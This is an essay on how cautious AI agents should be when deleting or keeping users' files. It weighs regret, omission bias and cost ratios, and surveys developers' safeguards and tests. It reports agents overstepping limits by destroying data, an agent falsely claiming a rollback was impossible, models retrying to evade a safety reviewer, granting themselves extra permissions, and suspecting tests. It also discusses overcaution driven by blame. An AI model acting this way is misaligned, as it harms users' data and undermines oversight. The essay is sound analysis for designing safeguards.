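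Distress can also fade because people expect to get the item back. In *The experience of leaving a valuable object*, people gave up something they valued for a week. Those with strong hoarding tendencies reported more distress than the others, but negative emotions became less frequent in both groups as the return date approached. Their situation was more like having a file in a trash folder than losing it permanently.

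### What people never learn by keeping everything

A person who keeps everything never finds out which items they wouldn't have missed. Suppose someone keeps 100 old files and needs three of them over the next five years. Each time they need one, keeping the files seems wise, but nothing happens to show them that losing the other 97 would have been painless.

Deleting the files would only partly correct this overestimate of regret. The owner would notice three painful losses but would have no reason to think about the 97 files they never needed. Whether the files are kept or deleted, the experiences people remember all favour caution, so they can go on overestimating how much they would regret a deletion.

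In *Affective Response During a Sorting Task for Geriatric Hoarding*, Dozier, Young and Camilleri (2020) asked eight older adults with hoarding disorder to sort their belongings for 15 minutes. Four did not complete the task because they didn't want to discard anything. The other four discarded an average of 24 items each, and their distress ratings fell by an average of 40 points. The fears of the four who refused most need testing, but nobody knows how they would have felt if they had discarded something.

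An agent could supply some of the missing evidence by telling users how many files they restored after it moved them to the trash. But a low number wouldn't prove that the deletions were harmless, because people may not miss some files until the trash has been emptied.

### Is avoiding regret rational?

Even if an agent can forecast regret accurately, whether it should act on the forecast is a separate question. In 1982, David Bell argued in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* that money alone may not capture everything at stake in a risky decision. People who learn that another choice would have turned out better may feel an added sense of loss, and may be willing to give up some money to avoid it.

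Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published regret theory in the same year. The University of Nottingham's *Regret Theory* (2015) describes it as an alternative theory of rational choice under uncertainty, so its supporters need not treat a wish to avoid regret as a mistake. In a simple form of the theory, someone who gets x when the other option would have brought y values the result at:

u(x) + g(u(x) − u(y))

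Here u is the ordinary value of an outcome, and g is the adjustment for regret, which is negative when the other option would have been better. How regret affects R depends on how fast it grows with the size of the mistake. The table shows two ways that regret might add to the costs for the 40 old files, where the material R is 12 and the threshold for keeping them is 19. It leaves out any pleasure from having chosen well.

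| How much regret adds | Cost of a wrongful deletion | Cost of an item of clutter | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Half of the loss | 18 | 1.5 | 12 |
| A tenth of the square of the loss | 26.4 | 1.1 | 24 |

If regret is proportional to the loss, it makes a mistaken deletion and leftover clutter worse by the same factor, so R stays at 12. Regret is an added reason to keep the files only if large mistakes hurt out of proportion to their size, or if people regret deletions more than equal losses from clutter.

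Regret theory also allows preferences to be circular. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derived a form of it from basic rules of choice without assuming that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. How much a person regrets a choice depends on what they compare it with. A user could therefore prefer keeping a file to archiving it, archiving it to deleting it, and deleting it to keeping it, and no single R could describe that user.

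### The dispute over omission bias

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron consider it a mistake to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes their 1990 experiment, in which people imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill the child. Most participants would accept it only if it killed well under 9 children in 10,000, and the reluctant ones would tolerate about 5 on average. Baron and Ritov call this preference a bias because it prevents people from achieving their own goals, which presumably include keeping the child alive.

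Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, considered a similar choice from the child's point of view. The child wants the lower risk of death and gains nothing from someone else's wish not to cause a death.

An agent's user is in much the same position as the child. Suppose a failing disk will destroy 10 of a user's files, while copying everything to a new disk would corrupt 5 equally important ones. An agent that refused to copy them, to avoid causing any damage itself, would leave the user with twice as many ruined files.

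Critics doubt that people have a general bias towards inaction. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) asked 103 students and 192 other adults about vaccination choices. In both groups, a clear majority chose to vaccinate when the risks of the vaccine and the disease were balanced. People's intentions depended more on the regret they expected from each choice, which led some to favour vaccination and others to oppose it. Baron and Ritov addressed this and other criticisms in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, including the suggestion that people are sometimes biased towards action instead.

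If Connolly and Reb are right, an agent can't assume that avoiding regret means keeping more files. A user who was once embarrassed by an outdated file may dread keeping old versions more than losing one. But their finding doesn't show that expected regret is a good guide, since people may act on their forecasts and still be wrong about how they will feel.

### One file that nobody will open

Suppose a user gave up on writing a novel ten years ago. She will never open the draft again, but she would be upset to learn that an agent had deleted it. Keeping the draft does her 1 unit of harm by adding clutter. Learning that it was gone would cause her 20 units of distress, although she would predict 50. If the agent didn't tell her, there is a 1% chance that she would ever notice.

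| What the agent counts | Expected cost of deleting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Practical use only | 0 | Delete |
| Experienced distress, if the agent doesn't tell her | 0.2 | Delete |
| Experienced distress, if the agent tells her | 20 | Keep |
| Anticipated distress | 50 | Keep |

An agent that considers only outcomes can have reason to keep the draft even though she will never use it. Baron counts everything that matters to people's goals as part of an outcome, and he counts potential regret as a harm. If she wants the draft to exist, its survival is a good outcome even if she never reads it. On this view, the draft gets no extra protection merely because the agent would be the one to destroy it. The agent should be as willing to rescue the draft from a failing disk as to refrain from deleting it, if the rescue takes no more effort.

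The case for counting experienced regret is that distress is a harm, even when the lost file was useless. This distress can begin long before anyone knows whether the file will be needed. Kirkebøen and Teigen (2011), in *Pre‐outcome regret*, argue that people often feel regret between making a decision and learning how it turned out. The user might regret handing over her folder as soon as she reads the agent's report.

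But she can't be upset about a deletion she never discovers. An agent that tried only to minimise the regret she feels would have a reason to hide what it had deleted, which would also prevent her from restoring the draft in time. An agent that counts distress should assume that the user will be told about every deletion, and it should tell her about each one.

Anticipated regret matters in a different way, because the files belong to the user. If she says "I'd be upset if you deleted that", she is predicting her feelings but also telling the agent what to do. The agent may have good reason to doubt the prediction, and could mention that she has restored nothing from the trash in two years, but it shouldn't overrule her. A friend who threw out her manuscript because she would soon get over it would have wronged her, even if she did get over it.

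This argument is much weaker for files she has never mentioned. If she has forgotten a folder of exported spreadsheets, she has no expectation for the agent to respect, and it can only guess how she would feel. For those files, a realistic estimate of her distress is better than one exaggerated to match her forecasts. The choice of estimate can change what the agent should do. Suppose there were a 3% chance that she cared about a useless file as much as she does about the draft. Deleting it would do an average of 0.6 units of harm based on the 20 she would feel, but 1.5 based on the 50 she would predict. Leaving it does 1 unit of harm, so the agent should delete the file if it uses the distress she would feel and keep it if it uses her prediction.

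### Whose interests caution serves

A critic could object that giving regret a lot of weight protects the agent's maker from complaints more than it serves the user.

DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, showed that avoiding blame can be wasteful. In their online game, one player could take either 10 or 90 cents of another player's dollar. If the taker let a 15-second timer run out, the taker got 85 cents and the owner got nothing. Doing nothing was therefore worse for both than taking 90 cents. Yet 28% of takers let the time run out, and 51% did when a bystander could fine them.

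The tactic worked on bystanders, who on average fined people about 14 cents for doing nothing and 21 cents for taking 90 cents. But it didn't work on the people who lost the money, who rated the two choices about equally wrong, at 4.4 and 4.6 out of 7.

A developer may face a similar temptation, because outsiders hear about deletions far more often than about clutter. The comparison is imperfect, because the players were enriching themselves at someone else's expense and an agent that leaves clutter isn't. Still, it suggests that a developer could satisfy the public by making its agent more cautious than its users want.

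An audience can also change how people choose for others. In *The role of anticipated regret in choosing for others* (Kumano, Hamilton and Bahrami, 2021), 50 people chose between gambles for themselves or for a friend. Participants gave possible regret less weight when the friend would get the winnings, but more weight when the friend was watching. A developer who copied the caution of human helpers might also copy their concern for their reputation.

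The best reply to the critic is that a user can lose more than the file when an agent wrongly deletes it. Suppose an agent saves someone two hours a month, then deletes a document that takes three hours to rebuild. If the user stops using the agent for a year, they lose another 24 hours that it would have saved them.

Fernandez-Duque and Landers found a similar spillover. After the pricing game, students played a card game in which they could stop with their winnings or risk them for another dollar. Fourteen of the 18 students who had just lost narrowly stopped, compared with 6 of the 18 who had only imagined losing. A user who has lost one file may likewise stop giving the agent jobs it would have done well.

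Those lost hours harm the user, so it is fair to include them in R, but a developer could easily exaggerate them. If the agent is likely to delete wanted files again, the user is right to stop trusting it, which protects them. Clutter can also reduce trust, since people won't keep asking for help from an agent that leaves their folders as messy as before. The developer's lost subscription fee doesn't belong in R. A developer that makes its agent more cautious for the user's sake should be willing to let the user turn that caution down.

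## How cautious should the default be?

An agent's developer has to choose a default level of caution before users can adjust it. The cost ratio, R, gives a simple rule for choosing that default. Under this rule, whether the user can recover a deleted file matters far more than how strongly people dislike losses.

### The limit for a single file

Let p be the chance that the user wants an item, D the cost of wrongly deleting it and C the cost of wrongly leaving it. Deleting costs pD on average and keeping costs (1 − p)C, so the agent should delete only if:

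pD < (1 − p)C

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(C + D) < C. Since R is D/C, the limit is:

p < C / (C + D) = 1 / (1 + R)

With an R of 99, the agent should by default delete a file only if there is less than a 1% chance that the user wants it. Under the same rule, the earlier 5% threshold for the 40 old files corresponds to an R of 19. The spam researchers' ratios of 999, 9 and 1 correspond to limits of 0.1%, 10% and 50%.

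*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* examines classification when some errors are worse than others. Developers can try to make a classifier more cautious by changing the mix of examples it learns from, but the paper argues that this has little effect on some standard types of classifier. They would probably do better to estimate p as accurately as possible and then weigh how bad each kind of error would be.

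Doubling D to account for loss aversion, in line with the usual estimates, raises R to 198 and lowers the limit to about 0.5%. An agent can't easily make such fine distinctions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, treat language models' reported confidence as informative but too high. If an agent deletes 1,000 files because it puts p at 0.5% when the true figure is 3%, it will destroy 30 wanted files to remove 970 pieces of clutter. At an R of 99, the damage is about three times the benefit.

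A developer would also struggle to test an agent against a 1% limit. They would need about 300 deletions in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%.

### What a trash folder is worth

Now suppose the agent moves files to a trash folder. Restoring a file costs the user 1, the same as one item of clutter, and the user notices 5% of the mistakes only after the trash has been emptied. The average cost of a mistake falls from 99 to:

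D = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.9

With the trash folder, the limit on p rises to 1/6.9, or about 14%. That is about 14 times the earlier limit, whereas doubling D for loss aversion only halved it. Doubling the 5.9 as well still leaves the limit at about 8%. For the 40 files, the average loss is 198 if all are permanently deleted, 38 if all are kept, and 11.8 if all are moved to the trash.

But the 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

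| Share of mistakes noticed too late | Average cost of a mistake | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 34% |
| 5% | 5.9 | 14% |
| 20% | 20.6 | 4.6% |
| 50% | 50 | 2.0% |
| 92% | 91 | 1.1% |

The last row is realistic for some old files. If a user is equally likely to need a file on any day of the next year, and the trash empties after 30 days, the user can recover the file only 8% of the time. Most users in the public reports noticed the harm at once, but those reports are mainly about sudden, obvious losses. Moving the 40 files to the trash is better than keeping them only if users notice fewer than about 18% of mistakes after the trash empties. If needs are spread evenly over a year, the trash would have to hold the files for about ten months, unless the user reads a list of what went into it and spots the mistakes early.

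The agent also has to use the trash. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reported that Claude Cowork deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photos through the terminal, which bypassed the Trash. Apple Support helped the owner restore them from iCloud Drive. Agents can also underestimate what can be recovered. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts how an agent from the programming company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's database and told him a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back.

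Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, call an action fully restorable if it meets three conditions: there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Judging whether a tool meets these conditions is hard. When Sufi rated 148 tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the project's draft labels. Most of the others were higher, meaning harder to undo.

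Restoring a file can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file, someone else then edited it, and the researchers restored the earlier version. Restoring the whole file erased the other person's work every time. Merging the versions saved that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but when they were on the same line, the software had to leave the decision to a person. An agent that restores a whole folder to get one draft back could cause a similar loss, so it should restore only the missing file.

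Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, consider both whether an action can be undone and how much undoing it costs. In their example, a shopping agent can undo adding an item to a cart at a cost of 1, but reversing an order that has shipped costs at least 12. They suggest that an agent should ask a human unless it can guarantee a low-cost recovery in the worst case.

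By that standard a trash folder isn't good enough, because in the worst case the user looks too late and loses 99. Their framework has no probabilities, so the average of 5.9 can't be calculated within it. The average is a reasonable guide for old exports, since an agent will handle many of them and no single loss is a disaster, but the worst case matters more for the only copy of a thesis.

### When a question is worth the interruption

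An agent can also ask the user before acting. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

A program that can only act or wait should act when the chance that the user wants the action is above a single threshold, where acting and waiting have equal expected value. If the program can also ask, there are two thresholds. It waits below the lower one, acts above the higher one and asks in between. A question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but it is slower than doing what they want. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) had derived the same pattern for doctors, who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat.

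Let A be the trouble of asking the user about a file, and assume for now that the user's answer is always right. The agent should ask only if A is below both pD and (1 − p)C. For one old export with a p of 5% and an R of 99, the expected harm is 4.95 from permanent deletion and 0.95 from keeping the file, counting one stray file as 1. Asking would have to bother the user less than one stray file does, and few interruptions are that minor, so the agent should usually keep the file.

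Raising R doesn't change this, because the agent can always avoid a terrible deletion by leaving the file alone, so asking a question can only prevent clutter. Wang, Wang and their coauthors reach the same result for high stakes, where even a perfect check is worthwhile only if the loss from checking is less than (1 − p) times the loss from not acting.

Asking about many files at once can make a question worthwhile when asking about one file isn't. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) counts the burden of interrupting a person separately from the time they spend answering. Suppose an interruption has a burden of 1 and checking each file name adds 0.025. Asking about one file then has a burden of 1.025, slightly more than the 0.95 for keeping it. Asking about all 40 in a single question has a burden of 2, compared with 38 for keeping them. If they all come from one abandoned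 experiment, asking "Are you finished with this experiment?" might be even faster.

Users don't always answer correctly, though, and some approve prompts without reading them. The table compares the options for the 40 files when R is 99 for permanent deletion.

| What the agent does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Deletes all 40 permanently | 198 |
| Keeps all 40 | 38 |
| Moves all 40 to the trash | 11.8 |
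| Asks once, then deletes permanently (answers always right) | 2 |
| Asks once, then deletes permanently (answers right for 95% of files) | 13.8 |
| Asks once, then uses the trash (answers right for 95% of files) | 4.5 |

If users' answers are 95% accurate, asking and then deleting permanently is slightly worse than moving everything to the trash without asking. A "yes, delete it" lowers the chance that the user wants a file from 5% to about 0.3%, which justifies permanent deletion only if R is below 361. For a more valuable file, the agent can still follow the instruction by moving it to the trash. If the user has clearly read the list and wants the files gone for good, that is their decision.

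Zhong and colleagues' filesystem combines the two approaches by holding all of an agent's changes for one review at the end. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with it as without it and interrupted users less. In another 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and undid the harm in eight. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject it.

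The timing of a question matters too. Horvitz noted that unwanted help is more disruptive when the user is deeply focused on something else, and LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer messages. But an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, according to *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, because the user can answer while the agent keeps working. A tidying agent could send a list of the files it is unsure about near the start, keep sorting the rest, and withdraw a file from the list if it finds the answer itself.

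Horvitz also recommended "doing less" when a program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the time of a meeting, it showed the user the right week instead of guessing an hour. For files, doing less could mean moving drafts to an archive folder when the agent is unsure whether to delete them.

Users may also want an agent to ask before actions they can't undo more than before important tasks in general. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports a study in which students used an agent called OpenClaw for several tasks. The task the researchers had presented as having the highest stakes scored much like the low-stakes ones. Students lost trust and wanted confirmation mainly for a different task, whose effects were visible to others and hard to reverse. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the study can't establish that reversibility was the cause.

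### One command, thousands of files

The rule so far treats each file separately, but one misdirected command can delete thousands, so the agent has to check the target whatever R is. Suppose the user has confirmed that 38 of the 40 files are unwanted, so deleting them has a benefit of 38. There is a 0.1% chance that the agent's command will delete the wrong folder, which holds 48,000 wanted files. The average loss is 48 wanted files, which at an R of 99 is 125 times the benefit.

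How good does the check need to be?

| Protection | Average cost of hitting the wrong folder (R = 99) |
|---|---|
| None | 4,752 |
| A check that catches 99% of wrong targets | 48 |
| A limit of 38 deleted files | 3.8 |
| Both | 0.04 |

If a check misses even one wrong target in a hundred, the expected damage outweighs the benefit of tidying. A limit on how many files the agent can delete is more effective, because it works even when the agent is completely wrong about where it is. The software that runs the commands should enforce this limit across the whole task, since otherwise an agent that reaches it might run the command again.

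The loss of 48,218 files in September shows how useful it could be to count files before deleting them. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the agent deleted about 55,550 files when it was supposed to delete only about 7,300. The test environment contained 614 linked folders, and the developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone. A count that followed the same links as the deletion would have come to more than seven times the intended number.

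The first ten of the agent's 11 repair jobs had gone well, which might have made the developer trust it more. But an agent that fails a quarter of the time would still complete ten jobs in a row about 6% of the time, so a good record over a few tasks gives almost no evidence about a risk as small as 0.1%.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm an agent's steps, suggests exploring mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions regardless of the system's estimated accuracy. This suits deletions because an agent that is wrong about the folder will also be wrong about its own accuracy. Software can do much of the checking without interrupting the user. Before a deletion, it can look up the exact location, refuse to follow links out of the folder, and check that the number of files matches what the agent expected.

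### When keeping is the graver mistake

For some items, R is below 1, so the limit on p is above 50%. The agent should then be willing to remove an item the user probably wants if it has no better option.

A cloud server that costs $4 a day and runs for 60 days before anyone notices wastes $240 if nobody wants it. If rebuilding it would cost $60, R is 0.25 and the limit is 80%. Pausing the server is better still if that stops most of the charges and preserves the data. These figures apply only to an idle server. If a company's website depends on it, switching it off could cost far more than $60, so the agent needs to check what is running first.

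A file containing a working password is another exception if it's in a folder that strangers can read. Moving it to the trash may leave it readable there, and deleting it doesn't help if someone has already copied the password. The user needs to change the password and then erase the old copies. If the agent deletes the file first, it may destroy the user's only record of the password and lock them out. The agent should tell the user immediately, not in a report at the end.

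An organisation may also have to erase personal data, for example after a customer's request. Moving the data to an archive folder doesn't erase it, and the agent's own memory may hold some of it too. If the agent erases a customer's file but keeps a summary of it, the erasure is incomplete. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found no work that formalises how a deletion should carry over to everything that depends on the deleted entry, such as indexes and summaries. But the organisation may have a duty to keep some of the same records, so the agent shouldn't decide on its own that the data must be erased.

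Asking the user is worth much more in these cases. A perfectly answered question can save at most CD/(C + D), when deleting and keeping look equally bad. For an ordinary file with a C of 1 and a D of 99, that maximum is 0.99. If C and D are both 100, it is 50, so the agent can justify interrupting the user about a single item.

### Files the agent made itself

An agent usually knows much more about its own scratch files than about files it finds. It knows why it made them and when it finished with them, and it can often recreate them. That lowers both p and D. If recreating a temporary script is twice as much trouble as leaving it behind, R is 2 and the limit is 33%. The agent can then permanently delete a script that has only a 1% chance of being useful.

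The agent needs a reliable record of what it made. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a user's home directory for its own temporary backup and wiped it. A name like "backup" or "temp" doesn't prove who created a folder. The agent should record each item's exact location when creating it, and delete only items in that record.

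Before deleting an item on the list, the agent should also check that the user didn't ask for it and that nobody has changed it since. If the user asked for two spreadsheets to be merged, the merged file is the agent's work but also the point of the task. The user may also have started editing a scratch file or using a temporary script. If an item fails either check, the agent should treat it like a file it found.

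### Defaults by kind of item

Waghmare and Sufi suggest basing defaults on reversibility alone. Under their policy, an agent may make a fully reversible change and then tell the user, but may never permanently destroy anything on its own initiative. This is sensible for files the agent finds, but it seems too strict for scratch files, where asking permission would be more trouble than the occasional mistake.

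The defaults below use the value of the item as well. They apply only after the agent has checked the target.

| Kind of item | Assumed R | Limit on p | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own scratch file, unchanged since | 2 | 33% | Delete when the task ends |
| Installer that the user can download again | 4 | 20% | Move to the trash |
| Old draft or export, if the agent can hold it for long enough | 5.9 | 14% | Move to a holding folder and tell the user |
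| Old draft or export, if deletion is permanent | 99 | 1% | Keep, or include in one grouped question |
| Only copy of a photograph or signed contract | 9,999 | 0.01% | Keep unless the user names it |
| Idle cloud server that keeps charging | 0.25 | 80% | Pause if that preserves the data, and ask at once |
| Exposed password, or personal data due for erasure | Varies | Varies | Tell the user at once, then erase every copy once they agree |

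Every R in the table is an assumption, and so are the costs of asking. The R of 5.9 assumes that restoring has a cost of 1 and that users notice 5% of mistakes too late. Only the limits follow from the formula, and a developer with better figures can recalculate them.

The defaults can stay the same even when the numbers behind them change. If the user has a 5% chance of wanting an item, doubling any R in the table to account for loss aversion doesn't change the default. The share of mistakes that users notice too late matters more. If it were 20% instead of 5%, the limit for the 40 old files would fall just below their 5% chance of being wanted, and the agent should leave them where they are unless it can ask.

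## What defaults have developers given their agents?

A developer can make an agent cautious by training its model, giving the model written instructions, or limiting what the surrounding software lets the model do. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers have published enough about these choices to show roughly how agents treat files by default. Those defaults seldom depend on what a file is worth to its owner.

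### Training with a simulated user

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while the model was working. An agent that finds a file changed since it last looked might mistake the change for an error and restore the old version, erasing the user's new edits.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training the model to leave users' edits in place. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward if it didn't revert them.

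This teaches the model to handle a fairly easy case. The user almost certainly wants an edit they made a minute ago, so the agent should leave it alone even if a regretted deletion is no worse than leftover clutter (R = 1). The 40 old files are harder, because practice with fresh edits wouldn't teach a model much about whether the owner would miss those files.

### Instructions to the model

OpenAI also added instructions to the command-line version of Codex that tell the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Changing an instruction is much faster than retraining a model, but models sometimes fail to follow instructions or lose them in long sessions.

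*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source programming agent whose standing instructions cover safe actions and reading a file before editing it, among other things. OpenDev also repeats relevant guidance when the model is about to make a decision, so the model doesn't have to rely on text it received hours earlier. This might have helped in the reported cases where an instruction had dropped out of the conversation, but it would help less when an agent reads the reminder and ignores it.

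Instructions are the first of OpenDev's five layers of protection. The others restrict which tools the model can use, ask the user for approval, check for dangerous commands and run any checks the user has written. Users can choose manual, semi-automatic or automatic approval, and a log of file changes makes it possible to roll back the agent's work. Bui wrote the paper to share design decisions and lessons, so it is a better guide to what a careful developer builds than to how many files each layer protects from deletion.

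OpenAI's confirmation policy tells an agent when it must stop and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares four models with and without the policy. The models worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and project management applications, on tasks where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items made mistakes likely.

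| Model | Any unintended outcome, without the policy | With it | Destructive action, without the policy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved the unintended outcomes for each of the three older models but made little difference to Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions. Written instructions may therefore matter most for models that weren't trained to be careful.

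A score of 0.0% doesn't mean that a model is safe with files. These tests covered browsers and office applications, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol deleted home directories through misdirected commands.

Some instructions make deletion more likely. OpenAI warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that destroy data. A developer who tells an agent to remove temporary files at the end of every task takes a similar risk unless the agent works from a list of the files it created.

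### What the software allows

On a user's own computer, Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, which limits its edits to the current workspace. In the cloud, it works in an isolated container with no access to the user's computer. Both setups protect the user's home directory from a stray command, but such a command could still delete 40 old drafts inside the workspace.

Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six programming agents. The table's two middle columns apply to each agent's built-in file tools. Shell commands go through separate filters and, in some agents, a sandbox.

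| Agent | Changing a file in the project | Using files outside the project | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, blocks changes | On, but can ask to run a command outside it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Blocks | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but can ask to run a command outside it |
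| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Blocks | Optional |

Three of the six agents ask before changing a project file and three don't, so they share no default for a folder like the one with the 40 files. The settings depend on where a file is, not on how hard it would be to replace. An agent that asks about every change in the project interrupts the user for a temporary file just as it does for the only copy of a thesis chapter.

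Strict settings can also backfire by leading users to turn them off. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Suppose a strict safeguard would stop 99% of wrongful deletions, but 30% of users turn it off because it annoys them. It then stops about 69% overall. A milder safeguard that stops 90% and that everyone leaves on would protect more files.

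### A filesystem that holds changes back

YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, lets an agent make most changes without advance approval. It sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original on the disk. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS gives it a copy to edit. The agent sees a folder in which all its changes have taken effect, so it can keep working normally.

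At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user, but not the agent, can then apply the changes, discard them or leave the decision for later.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the later history, so the agent can return to it if going back was a mistake.

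YoloFS asks the user before allowing sensitive access, because undoing changes doesn't help once an agent has read a password. If the user doesn't answer in time, it refuses access. A user can set a rule for a whole folder and make exceptions for particular files inside it. Questions about a named file are easier to judge than questions about a long command.

A mistaken deletion is less harmful if the user hasn't yet applied the changes. After that, the file is gone, and a user who needs it months later is no better off than if the agent had deleted it directly. Moving files to a trash folder once the user approves their deletion would partly solve this problem.

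### What the filesystem's evaluation found

The 11 tasks with hidden damage each asked the agent to run a routine command that also harmed the project. In one, a code formatter deleted the documentation. The researchers hid some of the damage in readable scripts and some in compiled programs whose source code the agent didn't have.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight, without being told to look for it. In the formatting task, it saw that two documents were gone and two code files had changed. It restored the earlier snapshot, read the script and concluded that the script was "not a legitimate formatter". Showing an agent what its command did can therefore prevent harm that isn't apparent from the command's text.

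The three tasks Claude missed required more judgment. In one, a script copied the project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but assumed it was a normal part of deploying the software. YoloFS still held the original for the user to restore. But the test projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, and an unexpected deletion would be harder to spot among thousands of files.

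The 112 routine tasks each involved one operation, such as copying, moving or deleting a file. They tested whether safer software gets in the way of ordinary work.

| Setup | Tasks completed correctly | Average requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

Gemini prompted the user most often and completed the fewest tasks, mostly because its settings blocked access to files outside the project. Codex matched YoloFS on both measures by letting the agent change project files freely inside a sandbox. Unlike Codex, YoloFS could still restore those files before the user applied the changes.

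A program played the user in these tests. It accepted every request and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so someone who approves each action separately would get more requests. The tests also don't show how carefully a real person would read the list of changes at the end.

### When people approve out of habit

Decisions about approval contributed to the misuse of files in 105 of the 290 reports, including 80 in which the user's settings approved actions automatically. Zhong and colleagues explain that people accept this risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed choice, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. One command Codex generated in the routine tasks was 330 characters long.

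These figures are shares of reported failures, so they don't measure how often people approve prompts in ordinary use. But habit could make approval much weaker evidence that a file is unwanted. For an old file with a 5% chance of being wanted, approval from a user who answers correctly 95% of the time justified permanent deletion at any R below 361. If the user has stopped reading and objects to only one in five deletions of files they want, while approving all the rest, their approval lowers the 5% chance only to about 4%.

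That justifies permanent deletion only if R is below about 24, a threshold only slightly higher than the 19 that applied before the agent asked. If the inattentive user's R is 99, deleting the file because they approved it does about four times as much harm on average as keeping it.

Codex's Auto-review feature spares people some routine checks by having a second model review certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and block those it classifies as unsafe. The second model doesn't become less careful after 200 prompts, as a person might, but it may misinterpret a command in the same way as the agent it is checking.

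The agent also has to respect the answer when it asks for permission. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past a refusal from Auto-review in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to. But in simulated cybersecurity challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

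In another OpenAI simulation, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper for fixing failed code checks. Astra gave the helper more permissions than it needed and turned off approval for individual actions. Confirmation is a much stronger safeguard if only the user can change the approval settings. YoloFS, for example, accepts new access rules only from the user.

### How developers test for destructive actions

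When OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, it also created a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5.6 Sol later did worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, so models haven't improved steadily at this kind of task.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. It kept the earlier part of each conversation, had the new model produce the next turn and simulated the results of any tools the model used. An automated monitor then rated misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

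| Model | Tasks flagged at level 3 or above | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 0.135% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 0.063% |

Level 3 is defined as something close to misconduct that would make the user regret giving the agent the job. But a model applied that definition, not the people whose files were involved, and the counts include serious misconduct other than deletion. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

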